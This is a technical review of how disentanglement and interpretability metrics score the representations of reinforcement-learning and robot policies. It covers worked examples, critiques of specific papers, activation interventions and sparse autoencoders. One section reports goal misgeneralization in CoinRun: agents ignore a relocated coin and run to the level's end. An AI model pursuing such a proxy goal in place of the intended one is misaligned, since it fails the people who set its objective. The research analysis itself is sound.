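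They state as a general result that the MCC of a linearly entangled code approaches 1 as the correlation becomes perfect, but (u, v) is an exception. Its second unit is the difference between x and y, which matches neither factor well when x and y are nearly equal, so its MCC falls to 0.63 at 90%. Correlation can therefore raise or lower the score of an entangled code, depending on how the code mixes the factors.

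### Choices that change the score

Every score in the table needs a list of ground-truth factors, which someone has to choose. If the list contains u and v instead of x and y, the (x, y) code has a gap of 0 on balanced data. The (u, v) code has a gap of only 0.33, even though it matches the list exactly, because u and v are not independent.

The gap also depends on how many factors are listed. Raman lists 13 for the FourRooms environment: three for the agent's position and direction, two for the goal's position and eight for the positions of the gaps in the walls. If the factors are independent, a code with one clean unit for each of the agent's three factors, and nothing else, has a gap of 3/13, or 0.23. If only those three factors are listed, the same code has a gap of 1.

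The scores also depend on the code's axes. *Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions* (2025) recomputes the mutual information gap along directions estimated from the code, rather than single units, and reports improved scores for some models. On the balanced grid, measuring along the x and y directions would raise the gap of (u, v) from 0 to 1. Measuring along such directions suits the broader definition of disentanglement, which allows rotation.

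Researchers often estimate mutual information for continuous activations by sorting the values into bins, and the number of bins can determine the result. For example, when the outputs of the unit that computes 10x + y on the ten-by-ten grid are sorted into ten equal bins, each bin contains one value of x and all values of y. The unit then seems to carry information about x alone and has a modularity of 1. Its modularity is 0.91 with 20 bins and 0 with 100.

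Probe accuracy depends on the type of probe. From the same number, a linear probe predicts x with an R² of 0.99 and y with an R² of 0.01, while a decision tree with enough branches recovers both exactly. Low accuracy can therefore mean that the information is missing or that the probe is too simple to extract it.

A more powerful probe can also lower a DCI score. Joshi and colleagues consider two factors, where the second is the cube of the first, and a code that stores each in its own unit. A linear probe needs only the matching unit to predict each factor, so the disentanglement score is 1. Boosted decision trees can predict either factor from either unit, which spreads importance over both units and lowers the score.

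### Lost factors, noise and large networks

The (x, 0) code omits y but still scores perfectly on modularity, disentanglement and completeness. Joshi and colleagues prove a more general result for DCI. If a code keeps some independent factors perfectly and drops the rest, its disentanglement and completeness scores both approach 1 as the sample grows. They report a perfect disentanglement score for a code that omitted nine of ten factors.

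Their proof assumes that a lost factor has almost no importance and so almost no weight in the average. Yang and colleagues rescale each factor's importances to add up to 1, which gives a lost factor as much weight as any other. The score can then fall because the probe spreads that weight over irrelevant units. Two papers that both report "DCI" may therefore treat a lost factor differently. Under either version, informativeness shows that the factor is missing, unless it is correlated with one that the code kept.

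Large networks can also score well by chance, because when there are many units and few labelled states, some unit will correlate with each factor by luck. Joshi and colleagues show that for m units of pure noise and n samples, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is at least roughly √(2 ln m / n) when there are many more units than factors. In one test with half as many units as samples, pure noise scored 0.83. They consider the score unreliable when there is more than one unit for every ten samples, a ratio that a policy network with several hundred units can easily exceed.

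Extra units can also raise the disentanglement score of an entangled code. When Joshi and colleagues increased the number of units from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors, the score of a linearly mixed code rose from about 0.42 to 0.80, even though each unit still mixed several factors.

Modularity is vulnerable to noise because every unit counts equally, however little information it carries. With two factors, a useless unit gets a modularity of 0.75 if its estimated information happens to be 0.02 bit for one factor and 0.01 bit for the other. *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* (2026) leaves modularity out of its main ranking of models because the score has a high chance level.

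### Do the scores agree?

Different metrics can give the same model very different scores. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) evaluated a standard variational autoencoder on 3D Shapes and reported averages over three runs of 0.67 for DCI, 0.035 for the mutual information gap and 0.77 for the FactorVAE score. To compute the FactorVAE score, researchers hold one factor fixed, vary the others, and test whether the unit that changes least identifies the fixed factor.

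A model like this could look well disentangled or almost completely entangled, depending on the score. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a code that stores each factor in several units, each encoding only that factor, would have a low gap and a high disentanglement score. But they make a single score hard to interpret.

Agreement is better when researchers estimate the same quantity in different ways. *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2025) used two estimators of mutual information, which gave different absolute values but ranked the methods consistently. Comparing models within one study is therefore safer than comparing a gap of 0.4 in one paper with a gap of 0.5 in another.

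### Scoring a latent-action model against robot movements

The GDLAM study illustrates these issues in a current robotics model. A latent-action model takes two consecutive video frames and infers a code for what changed between them. A second network uses that code to predict the later frame, so training needs no recorded actions. Earlier models put everything into a single code, while GDLAM divides its code into four groups of 32 numbers and uses training penalties to separate them.

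After training, Yang and colleagues scored the codes by comparing them with recorded robot actions from 5,000 new transitions. These actions serve as labels, although they call the evaluation label-free because training uses no labels for the factors. Each action has seven dimensions, six for the movement of the end of the arm and one for the gripper. GDLAM scored 0.86 for modularity, 0.68 for the mutual information gap and 0.88 for DCI, against 0.58, 0.37 and 0.60 for the best of five other models.

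Some of GDLAM's advantage in modularity could come from the way the score counts groups, because the comparison treats GDLAM's code as four groups and every other model's code as one. A single block that is equally informative about all seven dimensions scores 0, however neatly the numbers inside it are arranged. If four groups divide the seven dimensions into two, two, two and one, with equal information about each, the score is 0.875, so GDLAM's 0.86 is compatible with most groups mixing two dimensions.

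The DCI scores can't have used the same division. Under Yang and colleagues' formula, a single block would score exactly 0, yet the other models scored between 0.49 and 0.60. The scores were presumably calculated by treating each number in a code separately. The paper also gives two DCI values for the model without the penalty that separates static appearance from movement, 0.64 in one table and 0.83 in another, and doesn't explain the difference.

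At best, these scores show that the code is organized along the recorded dimensions of the robot's movement. GDLAM was designed to separate camera motion, object motion and contact, but the scores can't show that it does, because none of these is among the factors. The recorded dimensions are also probably correlated, since a gripper tends to close after the arm has moved down to an object.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that merely decorrelated codes can satisfy such scores, so they also intervened on the code. They added noise to one group at a time, decoded the predicted frame and measured the change in each group's image region. For GDLAM, the average response was 0.91 in the perturbed group's own region and 0.05 in the others' regions. For the best of the other models, with its code split in half, it was 0.68 and 0.24. The researchers also tried to predict each group from the remaining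 ones, with an R² of 0.14 for GDLAM and 0.47 for that model.

The intervention is better evidence of separation than the scores, because it changes one group while the rest stay fixed. But the comparison favours GDLAM, whose regions come from masks it learned in training, while the other models had to use a fixed split of the image. The test shows that the groups have separate effects, but not which factor each group follows.

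### How to get a more reliable score

The most direct remedy is to choose the states independently of the policy. In a simulator, researchers can set each factor at random and pass the resulting observation to the encoder. Every agent should be scored on the same states. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues took a similar precaution when they tested ACF.

Balanced sampling is limited because some combinations of factor values are impossible, such as a door that is both open and locked. Others are possible but unfamiliar to the encoder, so a low score might reflect its poor handling of new images instead of entanglement in normal operation. It makes sense to report scores on both balanced states and the policy's own states, because they measure different things.

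If the policy visits every combination at least occasionally, researchers can give the rare ones more weight. Suppose the car obeys the light 90% of the time, and a sample has 450 states for each of the two common combinations and 50 for each of the two rare ones. Weighting each rare state nine times as heavily makes the combinations count equally. The estimate will then be noisier, because 100 states carry half the total weight.

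The interventional robustness score, which *Variational decomposition autoencoding* includes in its main ranking, deals with correlation in another way. It keeps one factor fixed, shuffles the others and measures how far the code moves. A robust part of the code stays where it is. This directly tests whether a part responds to factors it shouldn't, but it requires data in which those factors can be shuffled.

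For correlated factors, Träuble and colleagues recommend pairwise scores, which can reveal two entangled factors even when most pairs are well separated. Using 100 labelled examples, they fitted a linear correction that reduced the entanglement of size and angle from 0.38 to 0.17. Models trained instead on pairs of images that differed in a single factor often reached perfect DCI scores despite the correlation. Consecutive frames from an agent could supply similar pairs if only a few factors change at each step.

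Joshi and colleagues advise researchers to score a random code of the same size and report that baseline next to the real result. Yang and colleagues ran a similar check on their estimates of mutual information, which fell towards zero when they shuffled the pairing of codes and actions. For codes with more units than factors, Joshi and colleagues recommend using several scores and comparing the results with those of codes that have one unit per factor.

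Their advice for correlated factors is to prefer R², which is reasonable for checking informativeness but can't establish disentanglement.

No score can compensate for combinations of factors that never occur in the data. If a car always moves on green and never on red, a code that stores the light and the motion produces the same numbers as a code that stores the light twice. Telling them apart requires at least one observation of a car moving on red or standing still on green.

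## How can factors be found in a policy network when nobody has listed them?

The standard scores need a list of factors, which nobody has for behaviours that emerge in training, such as the phases of a robot's gait or its recovery from a slip. Wang and colleagues therefore take the factors from the trained policy. They use simple rules to describe when each neuron responds in a particular way, then use these rules in place of the list.

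### Strategies as factors

Wang and colleagues treat a policy's strategies as its factors of variation. In practice, each strategy is a set of states in which a neuron's activity is roughly the same, such as "the pendulum is left of upright and moving clockwise". Each strategy is a yes-or-no factor because the robot's state at any moment is either in the set or not.

Unlike the grid's x and y, these factors do not change independently of each other. If a neuron has one rule for the stance phase of a gait and another for the flight phase, the first stops applying when the second begins. The rules also describe only when a neuron responds, so someone has to watch the robot to see what the robot is doing at those moments.

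*Learning Tree Interpretation from Object Representation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trains a separate representation to capture the independent factors of the objects the agent sees, and fits a decision tree that predicts the agent's action values from those factors. The factors don't come from the policy's neurons, so they can't show how those neurons divide up the task.

### From neurons to rules

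The method of Wang and colleagues has five steps:

1. Run the trained policy and record the environment's state and each neuron's activity at every time step.
2. For each neuron, fit a decision tree that predicts its activity from the state. The tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the angle above 0.27?", and makes one prediction for each series of answers.
3. Read each path through the tree as a rule that joins the answers with "and".
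4. Train a second tree to guess, from the neuron's activity alone, which path the current state is on.
5. Pool the paths from all the neurons and treat each one as a factor.

To keep the rules short, the first tree has at most three questions on any path, and each path must cover at least 10% of the recorded states.

In one network trained to balance a pendulum, the tree for the first neuron tests only whether the pendulum's angular velocity is above 0.33. The tree for the second neuron uses only the angle, with thresholds at −0.07 and 0.27 radians, where 0 is upright. Nobody trained the network to separate velocity from angle, but these two neurons roughly do so. The other two neurons use both variables.

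Trees can be poor summaries of neural networks. According to *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021), which trains tree-shaped policies directly, a tree fitted to a deep policy can be arbitrarily worse than the original and can become large. Here the neural network still controls the robot, so a bad tree doesn't reduce the reward, but it misdescribes what a neuron does.

### Scoring neurons against their own rules

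The simplest score is the response variance. For each path of a neuron's tree, it measures how much the neuron's activity varies among the states on that path, then averages over paths and neurons:

V = average of Var( activity of neuron i, given path k of its tree )

A low value means that each neuron responds consistently whenever one of its rules applies.

Wang and colleagues also compute the mutual information gap and modularity, using paths in place of ground-truth factors. Both metrics need a correction because rules from different neurons can overlap. Suppose a grid has ten equally likely columns, numbered 0 to 9, and one neuron switches on when x > 4 and another when x > 5. The second neuron carries 0.61 bit about the rule "x > 4" because the two rules agree in nine columns. The standard gap for that rule would be only 0.39, although each neuron follows its own rule perfectly.

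The corrected gap for a path P uses the neuron i with the most information about P, and compares it with every other neuron j:

Gap = ( I(zᵢ; P) − largest I(zⱼ; P | Pⱼ) ) / H(P)

Here zᵢ and zⱼ are the neurons' activities, and Pⱼ is the path about which neuron j carries the most information. The conditional information I(zⱼ; P | Pⱼ) is what neuron j adds about P once we already know whether Pⱼ applies. It is hard to estimate, so the researchers replace it with a lower bound:

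max( 0, I(zⱼ; P) − I(P; Pⱼ) )

In the example, this is 0.61 − 0.61 = 0, so the gap rises from 0.39 to 1. The lower bound can be smaller than what the other neurons add, so the reported gaps can be too high but not too low, apart from estimation error.

The corrected gap no longer shows when two neurons duplicate each other. If both switch on at exactly x > 4, each carries all the information about the same rule, so the standard gap is 0, but the corrected gap is 1.

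Modularity also does little to distinguish the networks, because it averages over all the paths except the one a neuron follows best. There are often dozens of these other paths, and most have little to do with any given neuron. A neuron scores 0.95 if its information about the other paths is typically 22% of its information about its best one. All the modularity scores in the study's main results lie between 0.907 and 0.985.

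Two further measures check the rules themselves. Decision path accuracy checks the individual conditions of the rule guessed from a neuron's activity against the actual state. Logic conflict measures how often the rules guessed from different neurons contradict each other, for example when one implies that a value is at most 3 and another that it is at least 4. Wang and colleagues note that a contradiction can mean that the policy has incompatible strategies or just that the trees describe it incorrectly.

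### Six architectures, three tasks

Wang and colleagues compared six kinds of small network. One was a plain fully connected network, and four were recurrent networks (GRU, LSTM, ODE-RNN and CfC), which have a memory. The sixth was a neural circuit policy (NCP), whose four layers are sensory neurons, interneurons, command neurons and motor neurons. Its wiring is sparse, and its command neurons also connect to one another. Two of the researchers, Hasani and Rus, had helped develop NCPs.

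The researchers used three tasks. In Pendulum, the policy must keep a pendulum upright while using little force. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot runs in a vertical plane. In the third task, the policy drives along a road using camera images. The researchers analysed a layer of four neurons for Pendulum, ten for HalfCheetah and eight for driving. The Pendulum and HalfCheetah results are averages over five training runs.

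| Architecture | Pendulum: gap | Pendulum: reward | HalfCheetah: gap | HalfCheetah: reward | Driving: gap | Driving: share of route without a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCP | 0.365 | −557 | 0.216 | 5,823 | 0.390 | 1.00 |
| Fully connected | 0.301 | −489 | 0.182 | 5,187 | 0.135 | 1.00 |
| GRU | 0.276 | −560 | 0.183 | 3,857 | 0.161 | 0.92 |
| LSTM | 0.230 | −468 | 0.145 | 4,123 | 0.195 | 1.00 |
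| ODE-RNN | 0.306 | −534 | 0.188 | 3,473 | 0.159 | 0.42 |
| CfC | 0.289 | −489 | 0.160 | 5,195 | 0.139 | 0.99 |

The NCP had the largest gap in every task, by a factor of two in driving. It also had the lowest response variance in driving, at 0.007 against 0.012 to 0.019 for the others. The gap was not consistently related to performance. The NCP earned the most reward on HalfCheetah but the second-lowest reward on Pendulum, and three networks with very different gaps all completed the driving route.

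The other measures are less favourable to the NCP. On Pendulum, the LSTM had a lower response variance and the CfC had fewer contradictions between rules. On HalfCheetah, Wang and colleagues report that the NCP did better on all the interpretability measures, but in their table the fully connected network has slightly fewer contradictions (0.104 against 0.111). The NCP's decision path accuracy on Pendulum was the best of the six but only 0.47, which means that, by this measure, more than half of the conditions read back from its neurons were wrong.

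The researchers also repeated the Pendulum analysis with different tree settings. The NCP had the largest gap in four of the five settings, but the fully connected network had a larger one (0.380 against 0.343) when each path had to cover at least 20% of the states. Modularity was less stable, and the NCP came fourth in two settings. Modularity also differs between the paper's tables. With the same settings, the GRU scores 0.910 in the main results and 0.955 in the robustness check, which moves it from fifth place to a near tie for first.

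### Two neurons in a running robot

In the HalfCheetah NCP, the activity of one command neuron rises and falls with the gait. The neuron's decision tree separates the stance phase from the flight phase using the position of the back thigh joint and the velocity of the front shin, and its outermost branches correspond to lift-off and touchdown.

Another command neuron is most active in situations that could destabilize the robot. Wang and colleagues link one branch of its tree to a foot landing too early, which trips the robot, and another to a forward flip. They suggest monitoring this neuron to detect failures.

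The 2023 version of the work tested this by comparing reward in the four time steps after each branch became active with reward at other times.

| Situation | 1 step later | 2 steps later | 3 steps later | 4 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-touchdown branch active | 5.41 | 5.41 | 6.05 | 6.73 |
| Early-touchdown branch inactive | 6.24 | 6.23 | 6.03 | 5.81 |
| Forward-flip branch active | 7.15 | 6.43 | 5.39 | 5.00 |
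| Forward-flip branch inactive | 5.36 | 5.79 | 6.43 | 6.66 |

The researchers explain that an early touchdown slows the robot immediately, while a flip first carries it forward and then leaves it in a bad position. But after an early touchdown, the reward soon rises above its level at other times. Total reward over all four steps is only 3% lower than usual for the early-touchdown branch and 1% lower for the flip branch. An ordinary gait, in which the robot speeds up and slows down with each stride, could produce the same pattern. The tree settings make this more likely, because every path must cover at least 10% of the states, so a rare accident can't have its own path. The neuron clearly distinguishes moments in the robot's movement, but these figures don't show that it detects failures.

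### Are short explanations a separate confirmation?

If a policy is well disentangled, its rules should be short. The 2023 version reports the size of each explanation, which is the total number of conditions in the rules before simplification. On HalfCheetah, the NCP's explanation had 81 conditions, while those of the other networks had between 148 and 171. On Pendulum, the CfC had the shortest explanation, with 20 conditions compared with 26 for the NCP. In driving, the GRU had the shortest, with 60 compared with 66 for the NCP.

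We can use the published averages to compute Spearman's rank correlation between each score and explanation size across the six architectures. In this table, a positive number means that better scores go with shorter explanations.

| Score | Pendulum | HalfCheetah | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low response variance | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| High mutual information gap | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| High modularity | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.77 |

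With only six architectures, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and none does. The modularity result on Pendulum even changes sign, to −0.26, if we use the values from the robustness check. (The paper is inconsistent about which driving rules belong to the CfC and which to the ODE-RNN. Swapping the two lowers the driving correlations to 0.20, 0.60 and 0.66.)

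On HalfCheetah, the NCP had both the largest gap and the shortest explanation, so the correlation of 0.09 is surprising. But among the other five networks, a larger gap tended to go with a longer explanation. The NCP's result therefore doesn't show that the gap predicts explanation size in general.

Even a strong correlation would be limited evidence, because the same trees determine both the explanation size and the factors used in the scores. A neuron whose tree finds no rule adds nothing to the explanation size, so a network can have a shorter explanation because part of it is unexplained. In driving, the GRU, the NCP and the LSTM had the three shortest explanations, and each had one such neuron. Dividing by the number of explained neurons keeps the three in the same order, so the unexplained neurons don't account for the whole difference.

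The NCP's explanation on HalfCheetah may be short partly because some of its neurons are near-duplicates, which the corrected gap doesn't penalize. The tree for one command neuron tests only whether the angle of the back foot is above −0.05 radians, and the tree for another tests only whether the same angle is above −0.04.

### An entangled code can pass

The most serious problem is that the factors come from the same neurons being scored. The tree for an entangled neuron describes that neuron's mixture, and the tree's paths then count as factors.

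The two codes for a grid of two columns and two rows show the effect. The (x, y) code has one neuron for each coordinate, so each tree needs one split. In the (u, v) code, where u = x + y and v = x − y, each tree splits on both x and y and has a separate path for each of the four squares.

| Measure | (x, y) code | (u, v) code |
|---|---|---|
| Standard gap, with x and y as factors | 1 | 0 |
| Corrected gap, with the trees' paths as factors | 1 | 0.77 |
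| Response variance | 0 | 0 |
| Conditions in the explanation | 4 | 16 |

The standard gap separates the two codes completely when someone supplies x and y as the factors. With the trees' paths as factors, the entangled code also scores well, because u identifies two of the squares perfectly and v identifies the other two. The number of conditions is worth reporting because it distinguishes the codes, while response variance doesn't.

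But the number of conditions depends on which state variables the researchers give the trees. If they supplied u and v instead of x and y, the (u, v) code would have short rules and a corrected gap of 1. For driving, Wang and colleagues chose six variables: speed, heading, sideways and lengthwise deviation from the lane centre, heading error relative to the lane, and the curvature of the road. With this method, researchers don't have to list strategies in advance, but they still choose the variables used to describe them. Weather is not one of the six, so a neuron that tracks it cannot get a rule about it and may seem to respond to nothing in particular.

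A high corrected gap therefore shows that different neurons respond to different sets of states, and that we can describe these sets fairly briefly using the chosen variables. This helps us inspect a policy, but it does not show that the network separates the factors of the task.

### What the driving result leaves open

The NCP had its largest advantage in driving, where the policy learned by imitation rather than reinforcement. Wang and colleagues trained it to imitate a controller that had access to the car's true state, using about 200,000 pairs of images and control commands. The simulator generated the images from roughly two hours of real driving. Imitating such a controller may lead a network to represent variables similar to the car's state, which would make its neurons easier to describe with the six chosen variables. The NCP's lead in the gap was much smaller on HalfCheetah and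 Pendulum, where the policies learned from reward.

Each tree also takes only one time step as input, so the method divides a strategy that lasts several time steps, such as a recovery, into separate snapshots. Velocities give some information about the direction of movement, but not about how long ago a foot last touched the ground. If a recurrent neuron tracks that time, its activity will vary between states that are identical in the tree's input, and it will score badly on response variance even if it tracks the time perfectly. The comparison could therefore favour networks that use memory less.

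Wang and colleagues limit their main claims to compact networks. In a small extension, they applied the method to a larger model, the Decision Transformer. A version trained on HalfCheetah scored 0.007 for response variance, 0.981 for modularity and 0.167 (standard deviation 0.088) for the gap. The first two scores are slightly better than the NCP's on the same task.

With 128 neurons to interpret, though, there were too many rules for people to follow. The researchers reduced the number by building the factors from the ten directions in which the activity varied most, which accounted for 82% of the variance. They leave open whether these factors contain as much information as the original ones, and how much the new factors depend on the reduction method.

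In a small test, ten people saw the camera image and the rules extracted from the policy, and guessed which of two steering angles it would choose. The wrong option always pointed in the opposite direction. Participants guessed correctly 65% of the time with rules from the NCP and 60% with rules from the other networks, where chance would give 50%. They rated the rules as helpful in 97% and 81% of cases, respectively.

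The researchers conclude that the rules help people understand the policy's decisions. But the camera image alone often shows which way a road turns, and no participants saw the image without the rules, so the test can't show how much the rules contributed. The difference between the results for the two sets of rules is also smaller than the standard deviation of either result. Wang and colleagues describe the study as minimal and call for a more rigorous one.

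### Removing one neuron at a time

The rules describe what a neuron responds to, but the policy may not need that neuron. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing each of the eight command neurons from a driving NCP and measuring how much of the route the policy could still complete.

| Neuron removed | What its rules use | Share of route without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Heading and heading error | 0.24 |
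| 1 | Heading error | 0.07 |
| 2 | Heading and heading error | 0.09 |
| 3 | Mostly speed, sometimes sideways deviation | 1.00 |
| 4 | Speed | 0.97 |
| 5 | Sideways deviation, speed and heading error | 0.29 |
| 6 | Heading, speed, heading error and sideways deviation | 0.03 |
| 7 | No rule found | 1.00 |

The researchers had suspected from the rules that neurons 3, 4 and 7 would matter little, and removing any one of them had almost no effect. Neuron 4 tracks only speed, so it would score well on disentanglement, yet the car stayed on the road almost as well without it. Neuron 6 mixes four variables, and without it the car completed only 3% of the route.

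The result for speed may be misleading because neurons 3 and 4 have similar speed thresholds. The main ones are 7.41 and 7.72 for neuron 3 and include 7.45 and 7.78 for neuron 4. If either neuron can replace the other, removing them one at a time would make speed look unimportant even if the policy relied on it. Removing both together would test this.

Removing a neuron deletes everything it represents. When the car crashes without neuron 6, we know that the car needed the neuron, but not which of the neuron's four variables it needed. To find out, we have to change one variable's contribution and leave the rest of the neuron's activity as it was.

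## Can interventions and sparse autoencoders show which factors a policy uses?

We can test whether a policy uses a factor by changing only that factor and checking whether the action changes as predicted. We can change the factor in the environment, for example by moving an object, or in the network, by overwriting the activations that seem to represent the object's position.

### Readable but unused

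In the column task, the agent with the (x, y) code stored y but never used it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that the same can happen in trained networks, because later layers may ignore a property that a probe can read. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports such a case in networks that solve Sudokus, mazes and the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Linear probes could read many task variables from the activations, but removing the directions they found had only weak effects, similar to removing random directions. Completely removing one of the network's two internal states lowered the rate of valid maze paths by 32.5%.

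The direction that a probe reads in an agent's activations is not always the direction to edit. Suppose an agent stores its position on the grid as the pair (x, x + y), so that square (3, 1) becomes (3, 4). A probe can read x from the first number alone. But if we raise that number to 4, the code becomes (4, 4), which stands for square (4, 0), so y changes as well. To raise x by 1 without changing y, we have to add 1 to both numbers. In the (u, v) code, starting from square (3, 1), raising u by 1 and leaving v alone gives the code for x = 3.5 and y = 1.5, where the agent can never be.

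A large enough edit in any direction can also disrupt a network, so without a control, a change in behaviour is weak evidence that the policy uses a particular factor. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) tests reinforcement learning policies in environments governed by a hidden automaton, a small set of states with fixed rules for moving between them. The researchers edit the activations along the direction that encodes the automaton's state and check whether the policy's preferred action changes as the rules predict. They compare the result with that of an equally large edit in a random direction.

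*The Objective Decides* (2026) applies a similar test to learned models of physical dynamics. It replaces the model's value for a conserved quantity with the value from another example, then checks whether the model's next prediction follows the new value. It discards the finding unless two controls, one using a random direction and the other a probe fitted to shuffled labels, give results near zero.

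### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places. The agents still got past the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

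During training, going to the coin and going to the end earned the same reward on every level. The agents' reward therefore could not show which factor they followed, and more levels of the same kind would not have helped. Levels with the coin elsewhere separate the two factors. When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents pursued the coin much more often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins anywhere.

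The number of coins collected can be misleading, because an agent that runs right will hit some of them by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the standard training collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, and a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The small difference could simply come from the first agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Moving the coin shows that the agents don't follow it, but doesn't show what they follow instead. Each level ends at a wall on the far right, so the agents could be following the direction or the wall. Langosco and colleagues separated these two cues by making the wall passable. The agent walked through the wall all 114 times it reached it, which fits "move right" but not "go to the wall". The agent's critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, and its estimates were about the same whether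 or not the coin was visible. The policy and the critic had therefore learned to follow different cues.

Another of their tests separated colour from shape. Agents trained to reach a yellow diagonal line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. None of these tests used the activations, so they show which cue the behaviour follows but not how the network represents it. An agent that ignores the coin may have no representation of it, or may have a good one that it doesn't use.

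### Editing the target of a maze-solving network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of one of the networks from the same research. The network controls a mouse that earns a reward for reaching cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top-right corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes split, three distances between the cheese, the corner and the fork predicted the mouse's choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

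About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that roughly corresponds to the maze. The researchers inspected the channels and found 11 that became active at the cheese's location. To test these channels, they ran the network on a second maze and copied their values into its run on the first. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, copying from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing.

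Across 200 mazes, copying the channels' activations from a maze with the cheese in a different place changed the most likely action at the fork in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. We wouldn't expect 100% in the first case, because a new location can call for the same first step and the mouse sometimes ignores the cheese. The 11% shows that the channels also carry other information that affects the action. The cheese's location therefore has its own part of the representation, but it is not perfectly separated from information about the rest of the maze.

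The researchers also steered the mouse by editing activations. Setting just one of the 32,768 activations to +5.5 often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure this, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and computed the geometric mean of the step probabilities along the path to it. In 13 × 13 mazes, the result averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked even better, so the network must also track the cheese in ways they hadn't found.

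Their other edits worked in only one direction. They computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector during a run made the mouse less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar vector for the top-right corner attracted the mouse when added but did not repel it when subtracted, so neither vector simply controls the strength of a goal.

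### How a sparse autoencoder separates mixed factors

Mini and colleagues could find the cheese channels by eye because each channel is laid out like the maze. Most networks are harder to read because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more factors than it has neurons by giving each factor a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap.

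For example, two neurons can represent a key, a door and an enemy with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. The first neuron responds to all three, and no rotation of the two axes can give each factor an axis of its own. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the three directions as follows:

1. Record the activation vector h at many moments while the policy runs.
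2. Compute a large set of features, usually more than there are neurons. Feature i has the value fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · h + bᵢ), where the weights eᵢ and the offset bᵢ are learned.
3. Rebuild the activations as ĥ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each dᵢ is a learned direction of length 1 and c is a learned constant.
4. Adjust all the learned numbers to minimize ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …). The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes active features. (Some versions instead keep only the most active features.)
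5. Examine when each feature is active, and name it accordingly.

In the example, suppose each eᵢ equals the factor's direction and the offsets are 0. A key of strength 2 gives h = (2, 0). The key feature is then 2, and the other two would be −1 but are set to 0, so only the correct feature is active. If a door of strength 2 is also present, h becomes (1, 1.73) and both features are 1, half the correct value. The method therefore works best for factors that are usually absent, such as a gripper closing, and less well for the agent's column and row, which always have a value.

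Factors that always occur together are a bigger problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Merging them even lowers the penalty in step 4. Suppose the coin and the end wall have perpendicular directions and always appear together at strength 1. Two separate features would add 2 to the penalty sum, while a single feature pointing halfway between them would add only 1.41 and reconstruct the activations equally well. An autoencoder trained on the original CoinRun levels could therefore learn one feature for both, and we could not tell from its activity which of them the agent follows.

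### Features in a rule-learning game

In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that plays the Game of Hidden Rules. The agent sees nine objects, puts one at a time into one of four buckets and learns only whether the game accepts the move. Two hidden rules assign each shape to different buckets. For example, circles go into bucket 0 under one rule and bucket 1 under the other. The agent, a six-layer transformer, first imitated scripted moves and then learned from reward over 10,000 episodes. With its weights fixed, it often tried one rule and switched to the other after a rejection.

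The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations from which the agent chooses its moves, and tested it on 10,000 new samples. They selected features that were right at least 80% of the time about a shape or bucket. At least one of the selected features was active in 78.5% of decisions involving a given shape and in all decisions involving a given bucket. But when any feature selected for a bucket was active, the agent chose that bucket only 51.3% of the time, because each feature added its own false positives.

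One feature was active when the agent began an episode by putting a circle into bucket 1, a move that succeeded about half the time. This is consistent with the agent testing one of the two rules. However, Tan and colleagues matched features to moves without changing any feature, so the agent might not use this one to run the test. Their autoencoder was also trained to predict the agent's action scores, which favors features related to the chosen bucket.

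### Changing features in robot policies

Two 2026 studies changed features in vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These policies learn mostly from recorded demonstrations instead of reward.

Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, tested two such models, OpenVLA and π0.5, on simulated tabletop tasks. They used the path of the robot's hand to find recurring events, such as a grasp or a release, and ranked features by how clearly their activity changed at these events. They then changed one feature at a time while the robot worked:

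h′ = h + (α − 1) fᵢdᵢ

Setting α to 0 switches the feature off, and values above 1 amplify it. The edit does not change the part of h that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, and that part can be essential. At layer 16 of OpenVLA, the autoencoder reconstructed 99.9% of the variance in the activations, but when the reconstruction replaced the activations, the policy's success rate fell from 68% to 0%. π0.5 still succeeded more than 95% of the time in the same test.

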